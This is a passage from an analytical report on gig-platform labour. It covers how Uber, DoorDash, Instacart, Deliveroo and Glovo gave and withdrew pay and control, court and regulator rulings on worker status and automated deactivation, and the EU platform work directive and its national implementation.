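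Bonuses have since grown again. Ride-hailing drivers received an average of $317.65 in bonuses in the last quarter of 2025, a third more than a year earlier, while sign-up and referral payments fell. More of the money now depends on completing trips, and some offers require several trips in a row, so declining a bad one can cost a driver the bonus. Platforms also limited their help when fuel prices rose in early 2026. DoorDash paid couriers at most $15 a week, while a full-time driver's extra fuel cost $20 to $30, according to Gridwise.

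Pay rose when drivers were scarce and fell when they were plentiful, which fits both the dependence claim and ordinary supply and demand. The evidence from California is more informative because drivers' control there moved in the opposite direction from their pay.

### Control given and withdrawn in California

Uber's drivers in California gained unusual freedom before the shortage. A state law that took effect in January 2020 made it harder for companies to treat workers as contractors. In December 2019, Uber began showing every California driver the destination and estimated earnings before a trip. In January, it fixed its fee on ordinary trips at 25% and showed drivers that percentage in advance. Drivers could also reject requests without penalty, according to a news report republished by techyes. During 2020, Uber also let drivers set their own fare multiplier, up to five times the base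 fare.

California's new laws were clearly the main cause of the changes. Uber's *Keeping you in the driver's seat* attributed them to the laws and to drivers' feedback, and said they applied only in that state. Uber also used the changes in its defence, arguing in court in the summer of 2020 that drivers who could see destinations and set prices were truly independent, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Uber May Stop Letting Drivers See Destinations and Name Prices in California*.

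In November 2020, voters passed Proposition 22, which kept the drivers as contractors. On 8 April 2021, Uber announced that it was removing the fare multiplier and replacing its fixed fee with a variable one. On 18 May, it restricted trip details to drivers who had accepted at least five of their last ten requests. A cancellation counted as a refusal, and going offline did not reset the count.

In Uber's own example, a 10-mile, 20-minute trip in San Francisco cost the passenger $19.10, of which the driver received $14.33. A driver who set a multiplier of 1.5, and found a passenger willing to pay it, would have received about $21.50. Under the new system, the driver still earned $14.33, plus any surge payment, but could no longer ask for more. If Uber charged the passenger $25, its share would rise from $4.78 to $10.67.

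Some drivers also reported that their pay for trips from Los Angeles and San Diego airports had fallen to 32 cents a mile, from about 60 cents before the vote (Hiltzik, 2021, *Uber reneges on the 'flexibility' it gave drivers to win their support*). Uber said the change made short and medium trips more consistent and shortened drivers' waits in the airport queue.

Uber gave practical reasons for withdrawing the features. Passenger cancellations had risen 117% in a year. When the app matched passengers with a driver who charged more than the base fare, 80% declined and did not request another Uber ride. Pickup times had increased 56%, which the company blamed partly on drivers declining requests. Fox Business' *Uber considers ending fare-setting policy for California drivers* reported that drivers were completing fewer than 60% of requested trips at the San Francisco and Los Angeles airports,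 a lower rate than at other major American airports.

These figures support extending the competition claim to workers, because passengers who refuse a driver's price can switch to Lyft. But they come from Uber, and most of them compare California only with its own past. Pickups would have taken longer in 2021 even if drivers had accepted every request, because fewer drivers were on the road. California's features did not cause the waits in Miami. Uber's best evidence is a series of tests in which pickup times improved when it showed trip details only to drivers who accepted half their requests, but it did not publish the size of the improvement.

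The timing has two plausible explanations. Uber may have removed the features because it no longer needed them in court, or it may have noticed the problems they caused only when passengers returned, since drivers' refusals matter less when few people want a ride. Both could be true. If drivers' status had still been in dispute, removing the evidence of their independence would have been legally risky, and Uber might have accepted longer pickup times instead. Glovo similarly offered its Spanish couriers more autonomy while it was trying to keep them freelance.

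Uber took back this control while it was spending $250 million to attract drivers. A shortage makes each driver more valuable, but it also makes each refusal a bigger problem, because no other driver may be nearby. Uber therefore had a reason both to raise pay and to limit refusals. This case does not fit any version of the dependence claim in which companies give people more control when they need them more. Drivers could still leave, and one told NPR that he and two friends were about to become truck drivers. Thousands of drivers leaving individually put pressure on Uber to raise pay, but did not require it to negotiate over how the app worked.

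### Tips that replaced company pay

In 2019, two delivery companies gave up pay systems in which customers' tips reduced what the company paid. Suppose a company guarantees a courier $10 for an order and the customer tips $6. The company then pays only $4. The courier gets $10 with or without the tip, so the $6 that the customer believes is a reward for the courier saves the company money.

Instacart introduced a $10 minimum of this kind in autumn 2018. Its workers campaigned against it in January 2019, and one case drew particular attention because Instacart had paid the worker 80 cents when the customer had tipped $10, according to Grocery Dive. In February, the chief executive apologised in Instacart's *State of Pay* and promised to keep tips separate from company pay. Instacart raised its own minimum payment from $3 to between $7 and $10 for orders that workers both shopped for and delivered.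 It also promised back pay to workers who had lost money, according to Fortune (2019).

DoorDash faced the same criticism that February and kept its system. Abril's *DoorDash Changes Tipping Practices After Public Backlash* (2019) reports that it gave way in July, two days after a New York Times reporter's account of working as a courier revived the anger. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *DoorDash changes tipping model after uproar from customers* (2019) also mentions complaints from customers. They had a direct reason to object, since they thought their money was going to the couriers. Abril's *DoorDash and Amazon Change Their Controversial Tipping Policies* (2019) reports that Amazon had changed a similar policy at its delivery service Flex by late August.

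A DoorDash-funded study found that couriers' average earnings, excluding car costs, rose from $17.24 an hour in August to $18.54 in October. *DoorDash's New Tipping Policy Has Increased Driver Pay* (Abril, 2019) reported that the company announced a 12.5% increase, but the rise between those two figures is about 7.5%. Two months of company data cannot show a lasting gain.

The separation of tips seems to have lasted, but it protects workers less than it appears to. A company that can no longer subtract a $6 tip from its payment can pay less for every order instead. In 2023, Instacart cut its minimum payment to $4. Tips now make up about half of what American couriers earn per delivery, and a company can quickly reduce them by redesigning a screen, as happened in New York.

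### Shifts in Belgium and ten-minute deliveries in India

Deliveroo's riders in much of Belgium used to book their sessions in advance, and their statistics determined how early they could book. Missing work at short notice could therefore make it harder to get work later. Deliveroo's *Ride whenever you want from 30 April*, apparently written during the pandemic, announced that "free login" would replace booking. Riders could then start whenever they liked, and their statistics would no longer affect their access to work. Deliveroo already used this system in Britain, Ghent and Liège. A court in Bologna ruled in December 2020 that the Italian version of the statistics-based ranking discriminated against riders.

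Deliveroo said riders had asked for free login more than for anything else. The change also cost the company little, because it paid riders by the delivery. At the same time, Deliveroo ended some bonuses and promised more frequent temporary fee increases. When New York made waiting time expensive for delivery apps, some of them started scheduling couriers for shifts. Free login is therefore most likely to last where companies don't have to pay for waiting time.

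India's quick-commerce companies, which deliver groceries and household goods from small local warehouses, made a less substantial concession. Haq's (2026) *Quick commerce platforms to drop '10-min delivery' vow* reported that gig workers went on strike at Christmas and on New Year's Eve in 2025 over unsafe delivery demands and poor protection after accidents. The labour minister, Mansukh Mandaviya, then met the companies. ThePrint reported on 13 January 2026 that one of them, Blinkit, had removed its ten-minute delivery promise. According to Outlook Business' *Quick-Commerce Giants Drop '10-Minute Delivery' Promise After Govt Intervention*, Blinkit's rivals Zepto and Swiggy and the food delivery company Zomato also agreed to drop the promise from their branding and advertisements.

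Companies can change their advertisements without changing how fast riders have to work. According to exchange4media's *No more 10-minute delivery?* (2026), the government asked companies to stop both requiring and promoting ten-minute deliveries, but the reported agreements cover only the promotion. A news report on the website of Zerodha, an Indian stockbroker, describes the industry as still expanding later in 2026. Riders may feel less pressure if customers no longer expect orders within ten minutes, but there is no way to tell without data on delivery times, penalties or accidents.

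### Causes and results

The table cannot show how often pressure works, because reversals like these are a selected sample. Newspapers are more likely to report that a company backed down than that it refused to, and companies announce popular changes more prominently than unpopular ones. The causes listed are also judgements, since most of the companies had more than one reason to act.

| Case | Main cause | What workers gained | Whether it held |
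|---|---|---|---|
| Uber and Lyft bonuses, 2021 | Labour shortage | Money | Mostly not. Uber was cutting incentives by November 2021, and hourly pay later fell. |
| Uber's Upfront Fares, from 2021 | Competition for workers and better service | Information about each trip | Yes, but Uber stopped publishing its rates. |
| Uber in California, 2019–2020 | Legal risk | Information, freedom to refuse, some control over price | Mostly not. Uber withdrew or restricted it in April and May 2021. |
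| Instacart tips, 2019 | Workers' campaign and publicity | Tips, back pay and a higher minimum | Tips stayed separate, but Instacart later cut the minimum. |
| DoorDash tips, 2019 | Press coverage and customers' anger | Tips | Apparently, though DoorDash still sets base pay. |
| Deliveroo shifts in Belgium | Riders' requests, at little cost to the company | Control over hours | Unclear |
| Ten-minute promises in India, 2026 | Strikes and government pressure | Possibly less time pressure | The companies changed their advertising. The effect on riders is unknown. |

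Both tipping reversals mainly undid a policy the company had introduced within the previous two years or so. Counting them as gains overstates workers' progress, because many workers ended up close to where they had started.

Public anger worked best on tips, because customers could easily understand the complaint and felt cheated themselves. A rule that hides destinations from drivers who refuse too many trips is harder to explain, and it may benefit passengers. Campaigns that depend on customers' sympathy are therefore more likely to win drivers money than control over the app.

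None of the seven cases gave workers a right to take part in the next decision. Uber's California drivers had more control in 2020 than almost any other ride-hailing drivers, but they had no vote on the multiplier and no agreement that protected it, so Uber could remove it just by announcing the change in a blog post.

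## Court and regulator decisions on worker status and automated dismissal

Because many employment rights depend on legal status, courts have had to decide whether people who take jobs through an app work for the company that runs it. In other cases, mostly under data protection law, courts and regulators have ruled on which decisions a platform may leave to software.

### Control through the app

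Uber's contracts described its London drivers as independent businesses, with Uber as their booking agent. Lord Leggatt, who wrote the UK Supreme Court's unanimous judgment in the Aslam case, refused to start from those contracts. Parliament created the minimum wage and paid leave for people who usually cannot negotiate their terms. If Uber's description of the relationship settled the matter, Uber could decide whether the law applied. Leggatt also held that a clause stating that Uber did not direct or control drivers had no effect, because workers cannot sign away these rights.

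The court looked instead at how the work was organised. Workers need protection when they are subordinate to someone else and dependent on them, and an important sign of this is how much the other party controls the work. The judgment lists five kinds of control:

1. Uber set the fare and its own fee.
2. It dictated the contract terms for both drivers and passengers.
3. It restricted drivers' choice of trips by hiding destinations and penalising refusals.
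4. It influenced how drivers worked, through rules on cars, recommended routes and ratings.
5. It prevented drivers from building a relationship with passengers that could bring them future business.

Ratings counted as control because Uber used them to decide which drivers to warn or remove. Passengers could not choose a driver, whereas customers on a hotel booking site use ratings to choose between hotels, which set their own prices. Uber argued that it penalised drivers for refusing trips because refusals delayed passengers. Leggatt accepted that refusals caused delays, but the question was whether the penalties made drivers subordinate to Uber, and he held that they plainly did.

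The court accepted that drivers had substantial independence because they could choose when, where and how much to work, but it found that this freedom did not make them independent once they had logged in. It also treated the app as Uber's means of control, so whether a manager or a program logged a driver off made no legal difference. In the court's view, a company controlled the drivers, and the law could hold that company responsible.

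The case concerned two test claimants at Uber, which had about 40,000 British drivers in 2016. Uber then gave its British drivers holiday pay and a minimum wage, though not for waiting time.

In September 2020, Spain's Supreme Court ruled that a Glovo rider was an employee because Glovo set the terms of the service and owned the app, which mattered far more to the business than his phone and motorbike. Glovo did not agree to employ all its couriers until four years later. Spanish authorities are seeking about €450 million from the company in contributions and fines, according to Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026).

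New Zealand's Supreme Court dismissed Uber's appeal in *Rasier Operations BV v E Tū Inc* in November 2025, confirming that four drivers were employees. The ruling directly covered only those four. Earlier that year, the government had introduced a bill to make it easier for companies to classify people as contractors, so legislation can still undo what drivers win in court.

### Rulings in favour of the platforms

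In November 2023, the UK Supreme Court ruled against a union that wanted Deliveroo to bargain with it over riders' conditions in part of north London. The court held that the riders did not have an employment relationship that gave them the right to collective bargaining under European human rights law, because they could turn down orders, work for rivals and send someone else in their place. Few riders used substitutes, and Deliveroo had put the right to do so into new contracts shortly before the first tribunal hearing, but the tribunal found that the right was genuine. The union had applied for recognition in 2016, seven years before the Supreme Court's ruling.

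The Amsterdam District Court (2021) held that Uber drivers were employees covered by the taxi industry's collective agreement, and described Uber's control through the app as "modern employer authority". A court suspended that ruling in 2022 while Uber appealed. But the Dutch Supreme Court said in February 2025 that judges must give full weight to signs that a driver runs a real business. The professional services network GGI explains that two drivers who do identical work can therefore have different legal status.

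On 27 January 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the drivers who had joined Uber's side of the case were self-employed. According to Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026), these drivers had invested in their own cars, chose their hours and trips, took financial risks and often worked for several platforms. The court refused to classify all Uber drivers as a group, so others might still be employees. DutchNews.nl's *Uber drivers may or may not be employees, appeal court rules* (2026) reported that the union FNV was considering an appeal. French judges had reached a similar conclusion about contractor status in July 2025 (Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri, *The EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026).

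The British and Dutch rulings on Uber conflict less than they seem to. British "worker" status is easier to obtain than employee status, and the British judges were examining the stricter app of 2016. The Dutch judges gave weight to drivers' freedom to refuse trips. A platform can therefore strengthen its legal case by giving workers more discretion, as Uber did in California and Glovo did in Spain. A union can no longer win employee status for all of Uber's Dutch drivers at once, so a driver who wants it may have to prove his own circumstances against a company with far more money for lawyers.

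### Article 22 and real human review

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people whether or not they are employees. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Article 22 gives them the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when a contract makes the automated decision necessary, but the company must then offer safeguards such as human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. The trade news site PPC Land points out that a platform may still score and deactivate drivers, as long as it doesn't leave the whole decision to software.

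Companies could easily avoid this rule if one click by an employee counted as human involvement. European guidelines therefore require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*). Draft guidance from the Dutch Data Protection Authority adds that reviewers must actually overrule the software when there is good reason to.

Three British drivers and one Portuguese driver tested the rule by suing Uber in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters. They sued in October 2020, after Uber closed their accounts for alleged fraud, according to The Next Web's *Uber is being sued by drivers claiming to have been sacked* (2020). Uber's software used dozens of rules to look for fraud, and two employees then had to agree before the company closed an account. In 2021, the district court accepted this as meaningful human intervention,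 according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq. In another case that April, the court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers within a week (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). But that was a default judgment, so the judges had not heard Uber's account of its reviews.

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had dismissed three of the four drivers by automated means alone. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber could not show how its employees had influenced the decisions, and that there was no evidence it had let the three drivers give their side. TaxiPoint adds that the reviewers worked remotely in Krakow and that Uber had not made their qualifications clear. Fountain Court Chambers, a London barristers' group, quotes the court as saying the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act".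 The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account.

The appeal court also gave drivers a right to know which factors the companies' software used to assess them and roughly how much weight each factor carried. In the related case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, drivers had asked about their "fraud probability score" and "earning profile" (WageIndicator, *Ola / Drivers*). In March 2021, the district court had already ordered Ola to explain one automated decision, the first Dutch order of its kind (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). Uber argued on appeal that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help people evade its fraud checks, but the judges held that these concerns did not justify withholding everything.

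The drivers did not get their explanation quickly after winning. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

Metikoš criticises the ruling for limiting the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. A company that adds real human review may therefore have to explain less. If a competent person makes the final decision but relies heavily on a fraud score, the driver may have no right under this provision to learn how the software produced the score.

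Article 22 is closer to the concerns of Kulveit and colleagues than most law on platform work, because it keeps people involved in decisions that a company could automate. The Amsterdam case shows how human judgement can disappear from a company's decisions even when the company employs people to exercise it. Drivers benefit from a competent reviewer, but the reviewer works for Uber and applies rules that drivers had no part in making.

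### Deliveroo's ranking and Glovo's scores in Italy

The Bologna court relied on discrimination law in its December 2020 ruling on Deliveroo's ranking. Simet and Bacciarelli note that riders lost access to shifts even if they had missed work because of illness or a strike. The software treated every absence alike, so it penalised riders for using a legal right. The court awarded the unions €50,000, but Deliveroo had already stopped using the ranking in Italy.

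Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, Glovo's Italian subsidiary, €2.6 million in 2021 because the company had not properly explained its scoring system to riders or given them an adequate way to have a person review its decisions. In November 2024, the authority fined Foodinho another €5 million after investigating the case of a rider who died in a road accident while working in Florence. Foodinho had sent him an automatic deactivation message after his death. The authority found that the company had unlawfully processed the data of more than 35,000 riders, so the second fine was less than €143 per rider. Foodinho was still making unlawful automated decisions three years after the first fine, which supports the persistence claim, although fines this small may not have given it much reason to stop.

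### Court supervision in Milan

Milan prosecutors have used a more forceful method, supervision of the company itself. They first opened an investigation into the treatment of food delivery riders in September 2019 (ANSA, 2019). In October 2023, a Milan court ordered Deliveroo and Uber Eats to pay social security and pension contributions for their riders, going back to 2016 for one of the two companies (ANSA, *Deliveroo and Uber must pay contributions to riders*, 2023).

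In February 2026, prosecutors placed Foodinho under judicial control, accusing it of exploiting 40,000 riders and paying some of them as much as 76.95% below the poverty line (LaPresse, 2026). The evidence included testimony from 39 migrant workers and an average payment of €2.50 per delivery, according to Eurofound's *Italian court places Foodinho under supervision amid worker classification dispute* (2026). A judge confirmed the measure on 19 February. Deliveroo's Italian company was placed under similar control later that month. Reuters' *Deliveroo's Italian arm to pay workers 40% more after labour exploitation probe* reports that, according to the order, many of its riders worked seven days a week and up to 17 hours a day.

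The prosecutors relied on a law against gangmasters, traditionally associated with exploiting farm labourers. A company under judicial control keeps operating, but a court-appointed administrator helps run it and must authorise management decisions (Monaci (2026), *Glovo under investigation for forced labour*). According to Eurofound (2026), the court also held that riders have a constitutional right to fair pay whether they are employees or self-employed. This let it act on pay without first settling their status. Glovo denied reports that the court had ordered it to hire 40,000 riders (LaPresse (2026)).

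Pay rose within months. In June, Glovo raised its hourly minimum from €10 to €14, according to Monaci's *Glovo, rider's situation improves*. The minimum applies from when a rider accepts an order and covers waits at restaurants. Deliveroo promised the same rate in August, along with a limit on working hours. But prosecutors opposed Glovo's request to end the supervision, saying the company was still exploiting riders and leaving at least 30% of their working hours unpaid. If they are right, a €14 minimum guarantees no more than €9.80 for each hour worked (14 × 0.7). Prosecutors also want Glovo to employ its riders. No criminal court has ruled on the allegations, so the pay rises so far have come from pressure during an investigation.

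### The €824,990,000 fine on Uber

The largest penalty began in 2020, when the human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the French data protection regulator, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. The drivers objected to how Uber informed them about their data, sent it outside the EU and used software to disconnect them. Because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, the Dutch Data Protection Authority took over the case, and it began investigating in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

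The authority dealt with the complaint in stages. It fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring their data to the United States. Its decision on automated deactivation is dated 17 August 2026 and covers conduct from 2018 to 2022. The fine in that decision was exactly €824,990,000, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

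The authority found that Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers on suspicion of fraud, such as taking detours to increase the fare. Software had also deactivated drivers with low ratings, some temporarily and some permanently. The authority found that no human was involved in these decisions and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a person should have looked at such decisions first, so a chance to appeal afterwards would not have been enough.

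Uber disputes much of this and has appealed. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber said the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026), and the authority agrees that the conduct has stopped.

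Uber's figure of 126 covers one year and one reason for deactivation. It leaves out every temporary suspension for suspected fraud, and the authority has not published a total, as The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* notes. The figure weakens any claim that Uber could not have afforded human review. If a careful review took two hours, one person could have handled all 126 cases in less than seven weeks. Competition can hardly have forced Uber to avoid so little work, though reviewing every fraud suspension may have cost far more.

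The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. PPC Land calculates that the fine equals about 1.85% of turnover, less than half the legal maximum of 4%. None of this money automatically goes to the drivers. The digital rights group PersonalData.io, which helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a separate lawsuit seeking compensation for them.

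In another pending case, Worker Info Exchange International argues that Uber's automated pay-setting and trip allocation still breach Article 22. These decisions affect drivers much more often than deactivation does. Its summary of the claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, includes an estimate that 48% of the Dutch drivers studied lost hourly income, by an average of €7,508 a year. These are the claimant's figures, and they imply that about half the drivers did not lose income. If the court agrees about Article 22, Uber might have to change how its software sets pay as well as how it dismisses people.

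### How long the decisions took

The table measures the delay from the first claim, complaint or official inspection to the decision.

| Case | First legal step | Decision | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveroo's ranking, Bologna | 2019 | December 2020 | About 1 year | €50,000 to unions |
| Foodinho, first Italian data protection fine | 2019 | 2021 | About 2 years | €2.6 million fine |
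| Uber's automated dismissals, Amsterdam | October 2020 | April 2023 | 2.5 years | Right to an explanation, later penalty payments |
| Glovo rider, Spain | 2017 | September 2020 | About 3 years | Employee status |
| Uber, New Zealand | 2021 | November 2025 | More than 4 years | Employee status for four drivers |
| Uber, Britain | 2015 | February 2021 | More than 5 years | Worker status |
| Uber, Dutch fine | 2020 | August 2026 | About 6 years | €824,990,000 fine, under appeal |
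| Glovo and Deliveroo, Milan | 2019 | February 2026 | More than 6 years | Supervision, then higher pay |

The conduct often began well before the first legal step. The Dutch fine came eight years after the earliest conduct it covers, and Uber's British drivers had signed its terms as early as 2013. Driver turnover is so high that most of the people affected had probably left long before a decision. The Milan figure is counted from the first investigation of the industry, which did not lead directly to the 2026 orders.

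### Whether a late, large penalty supports the persistence claim

The Dutch fine partly supports the persistence claim, because drivers who lost their income in 2018 have received nothing from it and Uber's appeal will delay the outcome further. An analysis cited by PPC Land found that nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by May 2026 had been annulled or were under legal challenge.

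But the persistence claim is about whether people regain discretion and voice, and by about 2022 Uber had put people back into deactivation decisions it had fully automated. The fine came too late to have caused that change. Earlier legal pressure may have persuaded Uber, because drivers sued in 2020 and Dutch investigators started work in 2021. The driver shortage of 2021 is another possible reason, since wrongly suspending a driver costs more when drivers are hard to replace.

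A late penalty can also influence what companies do afterwards. Suppose a company considering the same practice expects a 50% chance of an €825 million fine in eight years. At a discount rate of 8% a year, the expected fine has a present value of about €223 million (0.5 × 825 ÷ 1.08⁸). A hundred reviewers on €50,000 a year would cost €25 million over five years. Human review is much cheaper on these assumptions. But in 2018, when the GDPR had only just taken effect, Uber had no reason to expect such a large fine.

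The fine counts slightly against the strong version of the claim, in which people never regain what they lose to automation. It is weak evidence because platforms still need drivers and the penalty could be overturned on appeal. The law could also change, since the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 so that a company could sometimes rely on automation alone even where a person could have made the decision. If the EU adopts that change and platforms go back to automated dismissals, human review will have returned for only a few years.

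## The EU platform work directive and the ILO convention

Legislation can cover every platform at once, whereas court rulings often cover one company and a few workers. Two international texts are meant to do so. In October 2024, the European Union adopted a directive on platform work and gave its 27 member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. In June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers all vote, adopted the first global treaty on gig work. Platforms had strong reasons to weaken both, so these texts are the main test of the influence claim.

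### What the directive requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) creates a presumption of employment, which treats a worker as an employee if the facts point to direction and control, as national law defines them. It is up to the platform to prove otherwise because it holds most of the evidence, including its algorithms, and courts can order it to disclose that evidence.

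The presumption does not automatically make anyone an employee. It excludes tax, criminal and social security cases unless a country chooses to include them. It covers only work done from 2 December 2026, so a courier could not use it to claim holiday pay for 2025.

Most of the directive's rules on software protect self-employed workers as well as employees. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, collect data about them while they are off duty, or predict whether they will join a union or strike. They may not identify a worker by searching a database of faces, but they may compare a selfie with the account holder's photograph, as Uber does.

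Platforms must also disclose the main factors their software uses to make decisions, including decisions about pay, and the relative importance of each. Uber does not do this for dynamic pricing. A driver might then learn that the time of day matters more than the distance. But software may still set the price, and knowing the main factors would not necessarily let the driver predict what the next trip will pay.

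### How the rules would apply to a deactivated courier

Suppose a delivery company's software flags a courier in Slovakia for slow deliveries. By her first working day, the company should have told her in writing what data it collects and what could make her lose her account. If the company didn't list slow deliveries among the reasons, she already has grounds to complain.

Under the directive, a platform's software may recommend closing a worker's account, but a person has to make the decision. The same rule covers suspensions and restrictions, and unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exceptions. The directive's preamble defines a restriction as any limit on someone's ability to work through the account. By that definition, a person would have had to approve each of the ten-minute log-offs that Uber's London app imposed in 2016.

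The company must give the courier written reasons no later than the day she loses access, and a contact person with whom she can discuss them. If she asks for a review, the company has two weeks to reply in writing. If the decision violated her rights, the company must reverse it within two weeks of making it or, where that is impossible, compensate her. But a courier who asks for a review on the tenth day may not get an answer until the 24th, after the deadline for reversing the decision has passed, and nothing entitles her to pay while she waits.

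She can take her ratings to another platform, which Tish could not do when Handy closed her account. If she sues, a union can act for her, and the presumption of employment may help her claim an employee's protection against unfair dismissal.

The directive requires that staff who oversee the software have the training and authority to overrule it, and bars the company from punishing them for doing so. But its rule on closing accounts requires only that "a human being" make the decision, and sets no minimum for how carefully that person must review the case. The Amsterdam judges who called Uber's reviews symbolic had to examine how the reviewers worked, and other courts may have to do the same. Some self-employed workers also have no right to an explanation or review under the directive, because an older EU regulation covers them as "business users", though a person must still decide whether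 to close their accounts.

The rule could also weaken the pressure to automate that the competition claim describes. Paying people to make dismissal decisions puts a platform at a disadvantage only if its rivals can avoid doing the same. Where governments enforce the requirement on every platform, none gains by automating dismissals first.

### Consultation without a veto

A platform must inform and consult its employees' representatives before it introduces an automated system or substantially changes one. The representatives can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay for one. Representatives must also take part in evaluating the system's effects at least every two years.

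A platform can consult workers and still go ahead over their objections, so workers gain more voice but no power to block a change. BiteFleet would at least have to tell its works councils about core decisions on the software in advance. Representatives of self-employed workers have rights only where the protection of personal data is concerned. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, calls the consultation duties onerous and notes that systems of worker representation differ widely between countries. Where employees have no representatives, the platform only has to notify them in writing.

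Platforms must also give workers a private way to contact one another and their representatives, and may not monitor it. In 2015, Uber drivers had to find each other on public forums. A channel that reaches everyone on the app could make organising much easier, and workers do not need to win employee status to use it.

### From the proposal to the final text

The European Commission proposed the directive in December 2021. Its version listed five signs of control, such as setting pay or restricting the freedom to refuse tasks, and presumed that workers were employees if the platform showed two of them. Social Europe's *Platform-work directive* (2024) warned that such a presumption can leave workers with the difficult task of first proving that the signs are present, as had already happened in Portugal and Croatia.

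In June 2023, national governments agreed to seek a harder test that required three signs out of seven. Negotiators for the governments and the European Parliament reached a compromise that December, but 12 countries opposed it, according to Eunews (2024). A softened version followed on 8 February 2024. Eight days later, France, Germany, Greece and Estonia blocked that too, although EU Reporter's *Protections for delivery riders, taxi drivers and carers* reported that 23 countries were in favour.

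Four governments could block the other 23 because a blocking minority in the EU needs only four countries, provided they have more than 35% of its population. France and Germany have about a third between them. The other two countries were Estonia and Greece, which was just large enough to bring the group above 35%. Greece and Estonia stopped blocking the directive in March 2024. When governments formally adopted it on 14 October 2024, none voted against it and only Germany abstained, because its coalition was divided.

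The directive's final text does not list the signs that a platform controls its workers. Each country decides which facts indicate control, as long as its rules make it easier for workers to establish their employment status. Wolters Kluwer's *Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive* compares this standard to the saying that anything that looks and quacks like a duck is probably a duck. Social Europe argues that countries cannot reintroduce a list as a hurdle, since reluctant governments and platforms would otherwise have had no reason to resist the text. Their resistance is weak evidence of what the text means, because they may have feared costs or legal uncertainty. Because the presumption is vague, it could help workers in a country with determined courts but do little in one whose government dislikes it.

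The rules on software in the Commission's 2021 proposal gave workers a human review after a serious decision. The final text keeps that review and also requires a person to make the decision to close an account, but it gives larger platforms two weeks to answer a request for review instead of the one week proposed.

### Influence shown and influence alleged

The votes show that several governments delayed the directive and obtained a softer presumption, but not that companies caused this. France already treated registered platform workers as independent, and Germany's governing parties disagreed with one another. Estonia is home to Bolt, a ride-hailing and delivery company, and the Estonian government may have responded to lobbying or wanted to protect a successful local business without being asked.

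Companies campaigned openly. Move EU, a lobby group whose members include Uber and Bolt, opposed the final text because it "fails to achieve a harmonised approach", while admitting that it was better than earlier versions, according to Delano, a Luxembourg news outlet. Uber urged countries to write national laws that protected workers while "maintaining the independence they prefer". Lobbying therefore moved from Brussels to 27 national capitals, where large companies can afford to maintain a presence and small unions may struggle to.

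The best-documented lobbying predates the directive by years. The Uber Files, leaked internal documents published in 2022, revealed how Uber had courted politicians and circumvented regulations between 2013 and 2017. They show that Uber had the contacts and the willingness to influence governments. But Uber was losing money at the time, so its investors paid for the campaign, and the lobbying is therefore weak evidence for a claim about gains from automation.

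Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026), a post on a personal blog, says that food delivery platforms in Germany have lobbied against a ban on subcontracting and that the government reportedly prefers a narrower test for employment. This is a plausible case of influence in progress, but the government could have arrived at the same preference as the platforms independently. Stronger evidence would be a record of a minister changing position, or a bill that contains a company's wording.

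### National law at the deadline

Stawiska (2026) reported for the news site EUobserver that only four countries implemented the directive on time. Haász (2026) names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing on 1 December, counted three, leaving out Lithuania, whose parliament passed its law that afternoon.

Including Lithuania on the list is generous, because the directive required national rules to be in force by 2 December and Lithuania's changes start in January, according to 15min's *Nuo sausio*. Parliament passed the law by 93 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, according to ELTA's *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*.

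| Country | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slovakia | Passed its law in September, to apply from 2 December |
| Estonia | Passed its law |
| Italy | Passed its law, after introducing a presumption for delivery riders in May |
| Lithuania | Passed its law on 1 December, with changes from January |
| Malta and Cyprus | Have older rules that give platform workers employment status |
| Czechia | Has some of the rules, and planned the rest for January 2027 |
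| Spain | Has a presumption, but only for delivery work |
| Portugal | Parliament rejected a reform containing the new rules in June |
| France | Is drafting a bill and expected to miss the deadline |
| Germany and Denmark | Had published no draft |

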